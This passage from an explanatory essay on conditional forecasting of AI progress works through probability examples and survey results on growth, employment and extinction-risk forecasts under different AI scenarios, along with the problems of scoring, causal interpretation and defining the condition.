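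He might agree with the forecaster about the technology but expect lenient judges, who will declare that A has arrived in half of the cases where she thinks it won't have. His probability for A would then also be 70% (40% plus half of the remaining 60%). But the judges' leniency doesn't make B more likely, so his probability for B should stay at 26%.

Or he might be certain that AI companies' computing power will keep growing fast. Suppose the forecaster considers fast and slow growth equally likely, and her numbers come from these estimates:

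| | Fast growth | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A by 2030 | 70% | 10% |
| Chance of B by 2035 if A has arrived by 2030 | 54% | 22% |
| Chance of B by 2035 if A has not arrived by 2030 | 25% | 5% |

Averaged over both columns, with each case weighted by its probability, these give exactly her 40%, 50% and 10%. A reader who is certain of fast growth should use only the left-hand column, which gives

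0.7 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 45%

The same 70% for A is therefore consistent with 26%, 38% or 45% for B. The reader can't tell which is right from the forecaster's three published numbers. He has to know why he disagrees with her about A, and she can help by saying what her estimate of A depends on.

### Growth and jobs under three scenarios

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used conditional forecasts to study the link between AI capabilities and the American economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast growth, employment and other outcomes as they actually expected them to turn out. They then gave the probability of three scenarios for AI in 2030,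 and forecast the same outcomes under each scenario:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robots can wash dishes as quickly as people.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

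The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, and respondents knew that regulation or other obstacles might delay its use. In their conditional forecasts, they were therefore predicting how those capabilities would translate into economic effects.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Their median forecast for annual growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5%. Under the three scenarios it was 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%, and weighting these by the scenarios' probabilities gives 2.5% again. (Averaging medians is only a rough check, but the numbers fit together well.)

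A reader with shorter timelines can substitute his own probabilities. If he gives the slow scenario 10%, the moderate one 30% and the rapid one 60%, he gets growth of about 3.0%. This makes rapid progress more than four times as likely but adds only half a percentage point to growth.

This period isn't a demanding test, because it ends just as the scenario's capabilities are due to exist. The forecasts for the middle of the century leave much more time for effects:

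| Group | Growth 2045–2049, overall | Growth 2045–2049, rapid | Participation 2050, overall | Participation 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025, so a fall to 55% would be a large change. An economy that grows at 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. But the median economist expects only one extra percentage point of growth almost two decades after AI surpasses people at most tasks.

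The economists' forecasts give no obvious number of years to add to a date for very capable AI to get a date for transformative AI, at least if transformative AI means growth above 15% in a year. Under rapid progress, the median of their 90th-percentile forecasts for American growth in the late 2040s is 7.0%.

Karger and colleagues also calculated how much of the uncertainty about growth comes from uncertainty about AI. They pooled the economists' forecasts and split the variance, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are, into a part between scenarios and a part within them. For growth in 2025–2029, only 5.1% of the variance was between scenarios. Learning whether the rapid scenario had happened would therefore remove only about a twentieth of it. (The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios.)

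The figure is low partly because economists think rapid progress is unlikely, so it can't account for much of the spread. But if they gave it a 50% chance and kept their conditional forecasts the same, it would still account for only about 8% of the spread.

Disagreement between economists about growth *within* a scenario accounted for 16.1% of the variance, while disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. This contradicts Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that forecasters mainly disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". If Karger and colleagues are right, these economists would still disagree about growth even if they all accepted the same date for AGI.

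The survey's results call for caution because fewer than 3% of the experts invited ended up in the final sample, and because the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept the forecasts close to past growth rates. The economists might also be wrong about what such capable AI would do. But a comparison with the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel supports the finding that forecasts of AI progress and economic forecasts are only weakly linked. In February 2026, the panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than the study's respondents did, yet its economic forecasts were much the same.

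### Conditions closer to AI milestones

A condition can also be a single milestone in AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Both groups then estimated the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast, so that each year brought as much improvement as the three years before GPT-5.

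The AI Futures Project needs a whole model to get from automated research to takeoff, whereas respondents to this question estimate the probability directly. This makes it easy to compare forecasters who use different models or none. But the pilot had only 18 respondents, so it is more useful as an example of how to ask the question than as evidence about the answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also used the rapid scenario in further questions to its expert panel. In spring 2026, it asked when the scenario would arrive, alongside its question about AGI. A later wave covered possible harms from AI, including global catastrophes, authoritarianism and cybercrime, and the next covered benefits. According to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel's forecasts suggest that rapid progress could bring a 10-year jump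 in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that cannot currently be eradicated.

Ten more years of life would be an enormous change, while one more percentage point of economic growth is within historical experience. The two forecasts come from different groups, the panel and the economists in the other study, so they may not form one consistent view. Still, they show why a forecaster should give a separate conditional probability for each outcome. A single estimate of the time from "rapid AI" to "transformation" would hide the possibility that medicine changes quickly and growth doesn't.

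### Which events are worth conditioning on

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the events that would most change a forecast. A conditional tree is a diagram that branches according to whether each event happens, with a probability at the end of each branch. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and 3 skilled forecasters about what would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions with definite criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

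The researchers ranked the questions by how much the answer to each would change a forecaster's estimate on average. A question therefore ranks high only if the event would matter a lot and has a reasonable chance of happening. In the example at the start of this section, the estimate for B is 26%. It would rise by 24 points if A arrived and fall by 16 if A didn't, for an average change of about 19 points. If A had only a 1% chance, its arrival would raise the estimate for B by almost 40 points, but the average change would be less than one point.

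McCaslin and colleagues compared a selection of their questions with popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. They scored each one as a percentage of the most informative answer possible:

| Question | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Turing test bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor | Platform | 0.27% |
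| Parity between human and machine intelligence | Platform | 0.14% |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platform. The two milestones that most resemble AGI hardly changed these forecasters' estimates of extinction risk. Those milestones might have been much more informative about other outcomes, such as job losses, but how well known a milestone is remains a poor guide to what people can infer from it.

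The superforecasters learned most from questions about actual harm, while experts who were worried about AI also valued questions about whether developers had aligned AI with human intentions. Which conditions are useful therefore depends on who is forecasting. The exact scores mean little because the groups were small and the forecasters had to estimate very low probabilities quickly.

### Forecasts that nobody will score

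Some forecasting platforms, including Metaculus, also publish conditional questions in pairs, so that forecasters estimate how likely B is if A happens and how likely it is if A doesn't. Once the outcome of A is known, the platform cancels the question whose condition wasn't met, and forecasts on it don't count towards anyone's record.

In the example, the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that A won't arrive by 2030. If it doesn't, nobody will be able to check her conditional forecast of 50% for B. By the economists' own estimate, there is about an 86% chance that the rapid scenario won't happen, which would leave their forecasts for it untested. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the paper with the same title, the Forecasting Research Institute looks forward to learning whose predictions were most accurate. That will be possible for the overall forecasts, but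 probably not for the ones about rapid progress, which matter most for conversion.

A conditional forecast is scored only if its condition is met, which weakens the incentive to think hard about unlikely conditions. A forecaster who wants to do well on a platform has reason to spend her time on questions that are likely to be scored, and someone who wants to alarm or reassure people can give an extreme forecast for an unlikely condition at little risk. Asking for the chance that condition A and outcome B both happen doesn't solve the problem. That forecast is scored even if A fails, but the score combines the forecaster's judgment about A with her judgment about what would follow it.

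Even when A arrives, one outcome for B is little evidence of whether the 50% forecast was right. Forecasters would need many such pairs of milestones to build a track record. METR's time horizons could supply the conditions, because new models keep completing longer tasks.

Until such a record exists, consistency checks can catch some errors. The overall probability of B must lie between its probability if A happens and its probability if A doesn't, so a forecast of 50% if A happens, 10% if it doesn't and 60% overall is incoherent. Karger and colleagues ran checks of this kind and asked people to reconsider answers that failed. They still had to exclude 11% to 21% of the economists' answers from the variance calculation because the fitted distributions were incoherent. The fitting method may have caused some of those failures.

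### What would follow if someone caused A

A conditional probability is a forecast of B for people who learn that A has happened, which is different from an estimate of how much A would change B. In the table with fast and slow growth in computing power, B is 40 points more likely if A has arrived than if it hasn't. Suppose that a government paid a company to reach A by 2030 without affecting the growth of computing power, and that A causes all of the difference within each column. Reaching A would then raise B from 25% to 54% with fast growth and from 5% to 22% with slow growth, an average increase of 23 points. The other 17 points arise because A is more likely to arrive when growth is fast, and fast growth makes B more likely whether or not A arrives.

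The median economist in Karger and colleagues' study expects labor force participation in 2050 to be 55.0% under rapid AI progress and 59.2% under slow progress. On that basis, they attribute the loss of about 10 million jobs to AI. But they warn that worlds with rapid and slow AI progress probably differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

This distinction matters to a government deciding whether to speed up or delay a milestone, though not to a reader who only wants a forecast. Governments are the main audience for the recommendations in the RAND review. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to organise their work around conditional questions because decision-makers have made little use of ordinary forecasts. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular action would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues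 suggest asking how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

Some forecasts are conditional on a choice rather than on another milestone, so forecasters have to estimate what the choice would cause. Suppose a government would start a crash programme in AI only if progress had already been surprisingly fast. AGI by 2035 would then be more likely with the programme than without it, even if the programme had no effect.

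Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking respondents to estimate the effect of each of six policies in isolation, ignoring the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. The median economist thought that support for retraining displaced workers would raise participation in 2030 by half a percentage point in the expected course of events and by a full point under rapid AI progress. These are estimates of the policy's causal effect, conditional on AI progress, which an official needs when choosing a policy.

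Conditional forecasts can also be useful to people who disagree about the probability of the condition. Sarma and colleagues compare planning for AGI with planning for a war over Taiwan, which defence officials prepare for even if they think it unlikely. Someone planning for rapid AI progress needs to know what growth and employment would look like if it happened. They can plan without settling whether the chance is 14% or 40%.

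### Defining the condition

"Rapid progress" needs a definition as much as AGI does. The economic survey's scenario covers research, software, writing, business and robotics. If AI in 2030 were better than every freelance programmer but robots still couldn't cope with an unfamiliar house, it would be unclear which scenario had come true. Karger and colleagues asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best overall match. The economists' 14% is therefore partly a forecast of how such a panel would weigh progress in software against progress in robotics.

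Respondents may also have pictured the scenarios differently. Karger and colleagues found that people who departed from the written scenarios mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. A forecast of low growth in the rapid scenario could therefore come from pessimism about robots, which the analysis would wrongly count as a view about economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because the written explanations were fairly consistent.

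Depending on a question's wording, the answer may not be a probability. In an early survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute at first described as a probability and later corrected. An expert could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would not choose rapid progress. Using that 23% as the chance of A in the formula would therefore give a meaningless result for B.

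A reader can't use a probability of AGI by 2030 as the probability of the rapid scenario, because the scenario includes robots that can work in any home or factory, and the institute's definition of AGI doesn't require such robots.

### Conversion with its assumptions stated

Adding a fixed interval is a conditional forecast, though an extreme one. Someone who claims that B always follows A after three years gives B a 100% chance by 2035 if A has arrived by 2030, and no chance by 2035 if A arrives after 2032. The forecaster in the example makes the same kind of claim with less confidence. Conditional forecasts are therefore still a form of conversion, but the reader can see and change the assumptions. Stating the assumptions doesn't provide evidence for them, though, and the forecaster still needs evidence for her 50%.

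The method also becomes unwieldy with more milestones. She needs three numbers for two milestones, but seven for three milestones, because each may or may not arrive by its deadline, which makes eight combinations. Ten milestones would require 1,023 numbers. She can reduce seven to five by assuming that A affects C only through B, but that is the same kind of assumption that misled the reader who was certain of fast growth in computing power.

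Conditional forecasts are worth collecting for a few important pairs of milestones, partly because they show people what they should be arguing about. If AI progress is rapid by 2030, the median economist expects 3.5% economic growth in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expects 5.3%. Studying AI timelines further won't help a reader choose between these forecasts, because both already assume rapid progress.
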